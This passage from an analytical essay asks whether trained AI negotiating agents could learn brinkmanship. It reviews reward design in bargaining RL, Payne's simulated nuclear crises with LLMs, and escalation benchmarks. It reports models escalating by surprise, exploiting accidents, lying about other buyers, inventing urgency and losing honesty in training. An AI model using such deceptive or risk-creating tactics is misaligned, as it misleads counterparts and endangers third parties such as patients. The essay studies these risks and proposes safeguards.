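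What happens when the partner is a copy of the agent is harder to predict. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used a version of Chicken in which going straight against a swerving opponent wins 1, swerving loses 1, and a crash costs each side 100. They compared two shaping methods, both using programs far simpler than a language model. The older one, LOLA, predicts how an ordinary learner would adjust and acts on the prediction. Their own, M-FOS, learns from experience how its opponents change. These are the average scores:

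| | Against an ordinary learner | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Both methods win almost everything from an ordinary learner. But two copies of LOLA crash most of the time, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner that will adjust. M-FOS first trained against ordinary learners, which the researchers gradually replaced with copies of M-FOS. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that an agent outplayed a learner that only adapted to it, but the same agent clashed with a learner that shaped its opponents.

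LOLA's crashes are also a warning about the third premise, because an agent can learn a ruinous tactic from an accurate reward if it is wrong about its partner. The reward included the cost of a crash, and with these payoffs a player's resolve is 2/101, or about 2 per cent, but LOLA still drove straight at a copy of itself.

Training agents against many kinds of partner should help, and Hammond and colleagues recommend testing them that way too. But an agent may learn to tell its partners apart and bargain hard only with those that give in easily. In one of Tabacof and Joglekar's runs, which used ten times the usual learning rate, the seller's average score rose, but mostly because it did better against the test buyer from the same model family as its training partners. If the test had included only that buyer, the result would have looked like a general improvement. When this seller's talks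 failed, it had kept making counter-offers without conceding anything.

### What the reward leaves out

A developer has to decide how to score failed talks. The table shows what four groups chose, with scores for terms scaled so that the best possible deal is worth 1. The last column shows the resolve an agent would have when choosing between the best deal and the worst acceptable one, if a disaster scored the same as failed talks.

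| | Worst acceptable deal | No deal | Implied resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | 0 | −0.3 | 77% |

These scores suit the experiments. A shopper who walks away from a bar of soap has lost only the bargain. The trouble would come if a developer used the same scoring for the hospital contract, where the talks can end with empty shelves. If the reward counts an interruption as no worse than giving way, then d and s are both 20, and the supplier's resolve becomes

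(20 + 20)/(20 + 20) = 40/40 = 100 per cent.

Such an agent would accept any risk short of certain disaster for a sure win, while its principal would accept a risk of at most 10 per cent. Counting an interruption as a loss of only 20 also makes the choice of partners matter less, because the 6 per cent threat would then raise the average score as long as at least about one partner in eighteen gave way.

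Liu and colleagues' results give some idea of how an agent behaves when it faces no extra penalty for failing to reach a deal. Against a strong seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, their trained buyer reached a deal in 75 per cent of negotiations, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4 as an untrained buyer. But the trained buyer's average score was more than twice as high, because its good deals outweighed the failures. Accepting more failures is sensible when buying a toaster, but it could do serious harm if each failure left a hospital without supplies.

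The obvious objection is that a developer who knows about the hospitals can include the full cost of an interruption. But the agent learns from that penalty only if interruptions happen in training. If a tactic causes a disaster once in 1,000 negotiations, the chance that a run of 500 contains none is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

About 61 per cent of such runs of 500 negotiations would include no disaster. A developer would need about 3,000 negotiations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. Suppose a disaster would bankrupt the supplier, at a cost of 30,000. A tactic that otherwise wins 20 would then lose about 10 per negotiation on average, but in most runs of 500 it would win 20 every time. These figures and the 100 per cent resolve are calculations, not findings about trained agents.

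Real training runs are often longer than 500 negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar's main runs each had 13,312 (104 steps of 128 negotiations). If the agent used the tactic every time and the simulation allowed for disasters, about 13 would occur on average. Rarity alone would therefore not necessarily hide the danger from a careful developer.

The scoring has a subtler problem. Suppose that blocking the extension gains 20 in 94 per cent of negotiations and leads to an interruption and a loss of 380 in the other 6 per cent. Blocking then loses 4 on average, while signing gains 5. The simulation includes interruptions at their true frequency and the reward counts the supplier's loss in full, so an agent that compared the averages would sign.

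In the earlier example of eight runs, two of them blocked, there is an 88 per cent chance that neither blocked run goes wrong, in which case each comes out at +1.73. If one does go wrong, it comes out at −2.64 and the other at +0.48. The program divides by the spread of the scores, which a terrible result enlarges, so no run in a group of eight can fall below about −2.65, however bad it was. Averaged over all such groups, a blocked run comes out at about +1.4. Training would therefore encourage a tactic that loses money, even though the reward accurately reflected every disaster.

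This too is only a calculation, and the size of the effect depends on the set-up. But other common ways of steadying the scores also make disasters count for less. Liu and colleagues cut off any score below −1. Miceli-Barone and colleagues replaced the scores in each group of sixteen with their ranks, so the worst run counted the same whether a sale had fallen through or something much worse had happened. A developer could keep the raw scores, but then a single disaster might greatly change the whole model, which is why people use these methods.

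### Whether an agent would find the tactic

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. In these bargaining experiments, the agents could talk, propose terms, accept or let the talks fail. None could hold back a delivery or do anything else that might cause an accident, so they could not have learned brinkmanship.

The agents did find other tactics that nobody had asked for. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate each agent's honesty from 0 to 4. Training a seller for profit lowered its rating by up to 0.72, although the reward did not measure honesty. One trained seller raised its average price above the most its untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money. When a single model was trained to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

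Liu and colleagues' buyer went through a period of deadlock. It first learned that low opening offers bring low prices, then made offers so low that sellers walked away. After about 20 rounds of training, it began to concede a little more and reached more deals. From about round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but it kept sellers talking for longer and closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals.

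In one test after training, this buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10, and later told the seller that it could go no higher than $30. The bluff worked. The earlier deadlock occurred because the buyer had pushed too hard. It was not really a threat, since the buyer gained nothing from the failed talks, and training on those zero rewards corrected the behavior.

M-FOS learned a strategy closer to a threat, known as extortion, when it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always chose its best reply. In any single round of this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Under extortion, the opponent does best by cooperating, but the extorter gets most of the benefit. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning program to discover this strategy, which mathematicians had described only ten years earlier.

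An older experiment comes closest to the hospital dispute. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained two small neural networks together, one to make offers and the other to accept or reject them. At first the second network accepted almost any offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to bring about the no-deal outcome, which hurt both sides, and the first network responded with fairer offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat.

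None of these studies shows training producing brinkmanship in the full sense, where the harm comes from a process that could escape the players' control. The accepting network brought about the no-deal outcome only some of the time, so its partner faced a chance of shared harm and gave way, which is much of what brinkmanship involves. But the harm came from the network's own decision. In both sets of Chicken experiments, too, a crash happened only because both players chose to go straight.

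They show most of the conditions under which training could teach an agent to create risk. The partners yield, failure has few consequences, and agents find harmful tactics by themselves. The agents only lack a way to endanger somebody, which a supplier's agent would have if it could schedule deliveries. Such an agent seems likely to try withholding a delivery sometimes, if only because language models are trained on a great deal of text about leverage. Researchers could test quite cheaply in a simulation whether the habit would survive training.

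Much of the danger could also arise without any such discovery. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers received a small penalty for long talks, but it began only after nine of the twelve rounds and never exceeded 0.05. An agent that has learned in harmless settings to hold out for as long as possible might do the same in the hospital dispute, where supplies run down while it waits. Patients would then be in the same danger as under brinkmanship, even though the agent was not using the risk deliberately.

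### Changing the reward

The developer could include outsiders' losses in the agent's score. As shown earlier, counting the patients' losses in full cuts the supplier's resolve from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but makes the supplier easier to threaten. Someone also has to put a figure on a cancelled operation, and group scoring can remove most of the benefit. With group scoring, adding the patients' loss of 1,600 to the supplier's loss of 380 would change the failed run's score in the example only from −2.64 to −2.65.

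If the supplier's agent also counts the other firm's losses equally with its own, it has no reason to bargain over price, because a higher price just moves money from the hospital group to the supplier. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded their shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, it ended up cooperating while its opponent betrayed it. When they instead raised the shaper's reward only for outcomes in which both cooperated, both learned to cooperate. The supplier's developer would therefore do better to count harm to patients and leave the hospital group's agent to bargain for a lower price.

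Another remedy is to make disasters more common in training than in life. If the simulation made the one-in-1,000 disaster a hundred times more likely, a run of 500 would contain about 50. But an agent that learned from these odds without any correction would give way to almost any pressure. The developer can correct for this by dividing the penalty for each disaster by 100, which restores the right average. This works only if the developer knows the true rate, and nobody has measured how often a blocked extension leaves a ward short.

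Group scoring limits this approach too. In the example with two blocked runs out of eight, training would discourage blocking only if it ended in an interruption more than about a third of the time. A developer also can't oversample disasters that nobody has thought of, so a simulation might include late lorries but leave out nurses who start hoarding gauze.

Penalising the act of raising the risk looks more promising, because the agent loses points every time it uses the tactic, not only when the tactic goes wrong. If the agent lost 20 points for blocking the extension, a blocked run that won the full rise would score 0, below the 5 for signing, and training would discourage blocking even if no disaster ever happened. Liu and colleagues used this kind of penalty to keep their buyer within its budget, ending the talks immediately with a score of −1 if it offered more. The untrained model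 exceeded its budget in about 10 per cent of test negotiations and the trained one in 0.1 per cent.

A program can check a budget by comparing two numbers, but checking whether an agent has raised a risk is much harder. If the penalty covers only blocked extensions, the agent may learn to choose the latest delivery dates or reply slowly when stocks are low. Looking for threatening language would not be enough. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that one of their trained models used language as bland as before, even though its offers had moved past what the other side could accept.

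In a simulation, the developer can avoid some of this by penalizing the risk itself. After each step the agent takes, the program can calculate the chance of an interruption, compare it with the chance if the agent had followed the firms' usual practice, and subtract points for the difference. This would cover slow replies and late deliveries as well as blocked extensions, without a list of forbidden acts. But the agent would lose no points for a danger that the simulation left out, and training might then steer it towards such dangers.

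## What tested models do when they can escalate

The trained negotiators had no way to endanger anyone, so their results cannot show whether a model would do so to win a dispute. Researchers have let models escalate in other settings, mostly simulated wars. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, comes closest to testing Schelling's theory because the players' moves could go wrong by chance.

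### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

There were seven scenarios. In one, the two states competed for the last deposits of some rare minerals. In another, each had intelligence that the other was about to launch its missiles. Every turn, each model did four things:

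1. It assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the other side.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose what it would really do, which could be something else.

Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn. Each chose from 30 ranked moves, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Eight moves were concessions, one was a return to the positions held before the crisis, eleven were non-nuclear pressure or fighting, and ten were nuclear. The side that escalated further gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

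Payne also added accidents. Any nuclear move, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong. If it did, the program replaced it with a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, so the players faced something like the risk Schelling described, in which a side can escalate further than it meant to.

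### What the 95 per cent refers to

The study became known for a 95 per cent figure that has been described inconsistently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The headline of the university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling, which is much milder than use. But the release later quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use".

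In 20 of the paper's 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. There were also 20 games in which at least one side reached the step for a nuclear strike on a military target, or a higher one. The game in which neither side reached that step must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond an announcement.

The rates for each model are more informative. They are shares of its 14 appearances, with the game against itself counted twice.

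| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Battlefield nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The second column probably overstates how often models decided to use a weapon. It includes every step above a battlefield strike, and two of these are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make before anyone had fired. Payne says models did so three times. The table also counts moves that the accident rule had raised to a higher step. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make a move more aggressive. It also points out that, by Payne's figures, even the most aggressive model chose a battlefield strike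 or higher in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

That sounds far less alarming than 86 per cent, but the two are compatible. If a model had an 11 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, the chance that it would do so at least once in fifteen turns would be

1 − 0.89^15 ≈ 83 per cent.

The average game lasted almost sixteen turns. The figure for the whole game matters more than the per-turn figure to anyone who has to live with the result of a crisis, because even one nuclear strike would be catastrophic.

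### Escalation without concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one, or even when it was losing badly. The mildest move was a return to the starting positions, which models made 45 times, about 7 per cent of all moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to surrender, or that they may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

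The rules of the game are part of the explanation. A model that conceded lost ground to any opponent that acted more aggressively, and it got nothing in return because there was no deal to sign. A game ended when one side had won enough territory or surrendered, when both launched an all-out war, or when time ran out. If the hospital group gives way to the supplier, by contrast, it pays more but gets its deliveries. An agent that never concedes in Payne's game might therefore still give way to get a contract signed.

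Most of the threats didn't make opponents back down either. After 268 nuclear-level moves, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25 per cent of the time. Both Axios and Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) present this figure as the response to actual nuclear use, but most of these moves were signals and threats. After a battlefield strike or higher, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the paper's main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix, which counts only 28 such moves. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents backed off after 27 per cent of them.

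Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. He may be right, but he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. A nuclear threat more than doubled the chance of de-escalation if that rate was 10 per cent, but lowered it if the rate was 30 per cent.

A low success rate also mattered less to the models than it would to a supplier blocking a contract extension, which gains only if the hospital group gives way. In Payne's game, the more aggressive side took territory that same turn, whether or not the other side was frightened, so the models had a reason to escalate besides pressuring the other side.

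At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. In one passage from Payne's essay, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. Surprise escalation works well for seizing ground, but it is poor brinkmanship because the opponent gets no warning.

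### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Claude's record fell from six wins in six open-ended games to two in six with a deadline.

In the contest for minerals, whichever side held more territory at the end of the fifteenth turn would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won. Claude had no further turn in which to concede, so the strike cannot have been an attempt to frighten it into doing so.

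In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. Khrushchev had drawn a similar conclusion about American resolve from US moderation in October 1962.

With so few games, the results could be misleading, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of all six coming in games with deadlines.

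It is harder to say that the deadline itself was responsible, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and those scenarios also made losing sound much worse. In one, defeat would mean imprisonment or execution for the leadership, and the player was told that "all options must be considered". In another, the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. When losing is as bad as the disaster, resolve is 100 per cent, so a player who believed these instructions and had started to lose would accept almost any risk.

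This suggests that, for the supply contract, the wording of an agent's instructions could matter as much as the deadline. A sales manager who types "we are finished unless this is signed by Friday" may mean only that it is important, but an agent that takes the sentence literally has been told that giving way is as bad as an interruption.

### Did any model rely on losing control?

With accidents in Payne's game, a model could in principle pick a move partly because it might get out of hand. But Payne doesn't report telling the models the odds beforehand. They learned of an accident privately after it happened, and the game then prompted them to consider telling the other side.

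None of the models ever told its opponent that the extra escalation was accidental, and the opponents assumed it was deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias". Telling the other side might have calmed things down without any downside, although the other side might not have believed it.

Some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because the other side might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini noted that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use this to secure its gains. Claude thought that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate deployment of nuclear weapons. These plans resemble Nixon's madman pose, except that the accident was real. In each case, though, the model was exploiting an accident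 that had already happened, and had not made its earlier move in the hope of one.

Gemini presented its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of turns and Claude in 14 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never did. The briefings must have contributed, since they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to run high risks. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept much the same style in either role. That fairly answers the charge that the briefings dictated everything, but it doesn't show that a model would present itself as unpredictable without being given such a character to play.

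The passage closest to brinkmanship comes from Claude's game against itself. One side wrote that it had to show that challenging it carried "unacceptable nuclear risks", even if this meant accepting a dangerous escalation. It was knowingly using a shared risk to pressure the other side, but it did not say that the danger lay in losing control. In another game, Gemini threatened to attack cities unless its opponent stopped, adding that "we either win together or perish together". The disaster would have hurt both sides, but Gemini would have had to choose it, so this was an ordinary threat.

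Elsewhere, the models treated loss of control as a cost. When Claude was ahead in one game, it kept to conventional forces, partly to avoid the miscalculation that nuclear signalling might cause. The models' many remarks about accepting risk are weaker evidence than they seem, because Payne's instructions required a model to explain its acceptance of risk whenever it planned to match or exceed the move it expected from its opponent.

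The models escalated, accepted the risk and took advantage of accidents afterwards, but no passage that Payne quotes shows one choosing a move because it might get out of control. Their behavior therefore differs from Schelling's tactic, though the difference might not matter to outsiders threatened by the missiles.

The accidents were also not clearly disasters for both sides. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of battlefield strikes in the other, and the accident rule pushed these up by one step and three steps. (Several of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text and other footnotes correct this.)

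In both accidental cases, Payne describes Gemini, the opponent, as annihilated. Every game in the tournament had a winner, and the rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a state could accidentally destroy its rival's cities and still win, which is not the outcome Kennedy feared in 1962. A player that understood the scoring had little to fear from its own accidents, and so would have had no reason to learn Schelling's lesson that the risk must be small enough to bear.

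### Role-play and other limits

Payne says 21 games are enough to identify the main patterns but not to be statistically confident of every finding. The models were also playing characters in an obviously artificial crisis. A model trained on many thrillers and Cold War histories may reproduce what those texts usually contain, and may act differently when negotiating a real contract renewal.

No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful with the same instructions and scoring. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, and he warned that the next versions might behave differently.

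These objections weaken any claim about how often models would start a nuclear war. They matter less for the finding that one model could look timid in some scenarios and reckless in others. A firm that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended talks would have misjudged how it behaves in other scenarios.

### Asking for one decision at a time

Two larger studies test single choices instead of a long crisis. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game in which each player picks one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. The models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time.

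They did better in the 379 scenarios based on Chicken, with an average of 77 per cent. The spread was wide:

| | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also played in Payne's tournament, where they looked far less cautious. The second column may explain why. Payne compares his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a clash is bad but giving way to an aggressor is worse. The two models were much more restrained where the scenario made a clash their own worst outcome, which suggests that they respond to the prospect of a shared disaster when it is stated explicitly.

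That is mildly encouraging for the supply contract, provided that the agent's instructions mention the cost of an interruption. But the benchmark scores Chicken by adding up the two sides' payoffs, and the total is often just as high when one side wins and the other gives way, so a "socially optimal" result could include an agent that successfully bullied its counterpart. The scenarios also leave out what makes a contest of risk difficult. The players choose only once, so they have no history of defiance, have no losing position to rescue, and cannot raise the danger gradually.

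*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to governments. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

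The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time. Over fifteen independent decisions, that rate would lead to nuclear use in about a quarter of crises, well below what Payne found. However, decisions in a crisis are not independent. Payne's models were usually responding to an opponent that had just escalated, and they lost territory if they fell behind.

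The benchmark's results on consistency may matter more for negotiating agents. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added to the prompt that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. This supports the suspicion that alarming language, as well as a deadline, changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

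A principal who tests an agent only once therefore learns little about what it will do in the next negotiation. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every test and varying the actors. A supplier could do this with its own agent, and could also compare how the agent behaves when its instructions call the price rise desirable and when they call it vital.

### Agents in ordinary bargaining

Nuclear crises are very different from a dispute about gauze. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents divide road space, one representing automated cars and the other cars with human drivers. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a fairly small model. Each agent requested a share of the road in up to five rounds, and they had a deal once the two requests added up to no more than the whole road.

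The agents reached a deal in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69 per cent. In all 330 failures, at least one agent had responded to a dismissive or pushy message by raising its own demand. This happened in only 2.7 per cent of the successes. The contrast is less remarkable than it appears, because two demands that keep going up can hardly meet. The researchers say the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

Failing to agree hurt both sides here. Each round of delay cut the value of a share by a tenth, so agents that hadn't agreed by the fifth round lost about a third of that value. The researchers then split the road in proportion to the traffic. This is more like a strike than brinkmanship, because the loss was certain and gradual. No agent could risk a collision by edging a car into a junction.

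Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents bargain when the person they work for is present, in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, over such things as a used car, a bicycle and an engineer's hourly rate. In some negotiations an agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult its user, played by another model, and needed that user's consent to the final deal.

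Adding a user raised a party's payout by 13.7 per cent on average and roughly doubled the rate at which agents misbehaved towards the other side, for instance by giving false information or inventing urgency. One agent threatened to go to other buyers when the game had none. When the user sent only neutral stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts did not rise, but the misbehaviour persisted. Across the experiment, misbehaviour did not correlate with how well the agents did.

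Nobody had asked the agents to invent other buyers, so agents without special training will evidently apply pressure on their own initiative. They did so more often when a user was present, although one might expect a user to restrain them. But a false claim about other buyers is only a bluff, and the worst possible outcome in these games was that both sides got nothing.

The table compares the five studies by two features that a test of brinkmanship needs.

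| | Worst outcome | Hurts both sides? | Can happen by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | All-out nuclear war | Not clearly, since one side can still win | Yes |
| Cobben and colleagues (Chicken only) | Both sides hold out | Yes | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | None, because the scenario ends with the advice | – | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | No agreement after five rounds | Yes | No |
| Pan and colleagues | No deal | Yes | No |

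None of these experiments clearly has both features. Researchers could fairly easily build one that does from the supply dispute by setting a known chance of an interruption for each day the agents go without an extension.

In some runs, the researchers could hide the stock level from the hospital group's agent and tell the supplier's agent that they had hidden it. If the supplier's agent then blocked the extension less often, it had probably been using the risk to bargain.

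## What a limit on risk costs, and how to bargain firmly within one

Suppose the supplier forbids its agent to let the chance of an interruption rise above 1 per cent. The hospital group's agent will accept 10 per cent, and each agent knows the other's figure. By Powell's reasoning, the supplier's agent cannot win a contest of risk, so it should give way on the first day. The limit then keeps patients out of danger, but the hospital group gets its price cut, worth 20 (in thousands of pounds, as before), at the supplier's expense.

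The price cut only moves 20 from one firm to the other, while a contest does damage on average. In Powell's illustrative case, an agent with 10 per cent resolve and no limit runs an average risk of 1.5 per cent. It wins about half its disputes, so its gains and losses on the price roughly cancel out. The expected damage is 5.7 for each firm (1.5 per cent of 380) and 24 for the patients (1.5 per cent of 1,600), or 35.4 in all.

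The limit reduces total losses by 35.4 but leaves the supplier 14.3 worse off, since it loses 20 instead of 5.7. The hospital group and the patients get the benefit. If the supplier counted the patients' losses as its own, it would lose 29.7 in the contest and would do better by giving way.

### Where the sum changes

The limit costs the supplier more when demands are repeated. If the contract comes up every year and the supplier always gives way, it loses 100 over five demands. In Powell's larger model, a state first decides whether to oppose its rival, and is more likely to do so when the rival seems less resolute. GPT-5.2's restraint seems to have hurt it in a similar way in Payne's games without deadlines. If a single contest would end the demands, even a supplier that took the patients into account would do better to fight than to give way twice. But one contest might not end them, especially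 as the supplier would lose about half the time. The more serious worry is that repeated cuts could put the supplier out of business, and the wards might then run short after all.

Keeping the limit secret changes the figures a good deal. Suppose the hospital group thinks the supplier's agent is an ordinary one. The agent holds out until the risk reaches 1 per cent and, given the beliefs in Powell's illustrative case, about 40 per cent of opponents give way before then. The last column assumes, as above, that both agents know the hospital group will accept more risk.

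| | No limit | Secret 1% limit | Known 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes the supplier wins | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Average risk run | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Supplier | −5.7 | −6.6 | −20 |
| Hospital group | −5.7 | +1.4 | +20 |
| Patients | −24 | −11 | 0 |
| Everyone | −35.4 | −16.2 | 0 |

On these figures, a secret limit leaves the supplier only about 1 worse off and more than halves the expected damage. The agent loses little by stopping at 1 per cent because timid opponents give way early. But it is still practising brinkmanship, only with less risk. The hospital group still doesn't know which side will give way, and that uncertainty is what causes crises. The limit may not stay secret either. If the hospital group sees the agent stop at 1 per cent three years running, it will probably hold out a little longer in the fourth.

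If both agents are known to have a limit of zero, most of the problem goes away. The price then depends on ordinary things like which firm has better alternatives, and neither firm loses 5.7. If both limits are 1 per cent, the agents may still test each other, but the total expected damage cannot exceed 23.6.

The trouble is that each firm would like to be the only one without a limit. These are the average payoffs, with the supplier's first:

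| | Hospital group's agent has a limit | Hospital group's agent has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent has a limit** | 0, 0 | −20, +20 |
| **Supplier's agent has no limit** | +20, −20 | −5.7, −5.7 |

The supplier and the hospital group each do better without a limit, whatever the other chooses. This makes choosing an agent a prisoner's dilemma, even if the dispute itself is a game of Chicken. Each firm loses 5.7 when both could have lost nothing, and a developer that sells only restrained agents loses customers to one that doesn't. If each firm counted the patients' losses in full, the bottom right-hand cell would fall to −29.7 for each, and restraint would become the better reply to an unrestrained opponent.

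A conditional limit is one way out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a known solution to the prisoner's dilemma in which each player instructs its representative to cooperate if the other player's instruction is identical, and otherwise to defect. The two firms could likewise tell their agents to keep to a zero limit if the other agent has the same rule. Neither firm would then gain by dropping the rule. But each would need to be able to check the other's rule, and the arrangement wouldn't protect patients if the supplier and the hospital group both preferred to fight.

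### Caution and bargaining power

Economists have long known that caution can weaken a bargainer. The standard result uses the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose the firms have 40 to share. If both value money in proportion to its amount, each gets 20. If the supplier is averse to risk and values a gain of x at √x, the solution maximises

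√x × (40 − x),

which happens when 40 − x = 2x, so the supplier gets only 13.3. A cautious bargainer minds the possibility of getting nothing more than it values the chance of getting a larger share, so it settles for less.

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that this can fail when an agreement might leave one side worse off than no agreement, because a more cautious party then needs better terms before it will sign. For example, a supplier that fears a jump in cotton prices may get a higher price for a three-year contract than a bolder one would. This exception doesn't help a supplier whose danger comes from failing to agree, because it concerns only danger that comes with the agreement.

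The result is also less reliable when bargainers wait for each other to concede. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* considers two people who can start producing something valuable as soon as one of them accepts the smaller share. The more cautious types concede earlier. But when the bargainers come from two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, greater caution in one group makes the other group worse off. In that equilibrium, each group's timing has to keep the other willing to wait, so if sellers become more cautious, buyers must concede faster. This depends on people spreading out their concessions in just the right way, and there is little reason to expect that of two programs that have never interacted.

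A risk limit is narrower than risk aversion. An agent can refuse to endanger a ward and still take a chance on next year's cotton price, or turn down a mediocre offer because a better one might come. A developer who made an agent generally timid to prevent brinkmanship would give away more than necessary.

### Refusing to create risk without giving way

In Powell's model, an agent can hold out only by letting the risk grow, so limiting the risk also limits how firm the agent can be. The supplier's agent in the supply dispute has more room to be firm, because it can refuse the price cut and offer to sign the extension on the same day. If the hospital group's agent won't sign, the group is creating a danger that the supplier is only tolerating.

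The limit should therefore cover only the risk that the agent creates, since a limit on the total risk would let the hospital group win any dispute by pushing it to 2 per cent. But under this limit, the patients stay in danger as long as both sides hold out. Once the risk passes 5.3 per cent, the supplier's own expected loss from refusing also exceeds the 20 at stake.

An agent with a risk limit needs other sources of bargaining strength, and the best is usually a better disagreement outcome. Suppose another buyer would pay the supplier 8 less than the old price. The supplier's agent can then refuse any larger cut and leave with proper notice, so a known limit costs the supplier at most 8 instead of 20. Without a limit, greater security can make bargaining more dangerous. In the earlier example, insurance raised the supplier's resolve from 10 to 19 per cent. A risk limit stops the agent from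 using its added security to run more risk.

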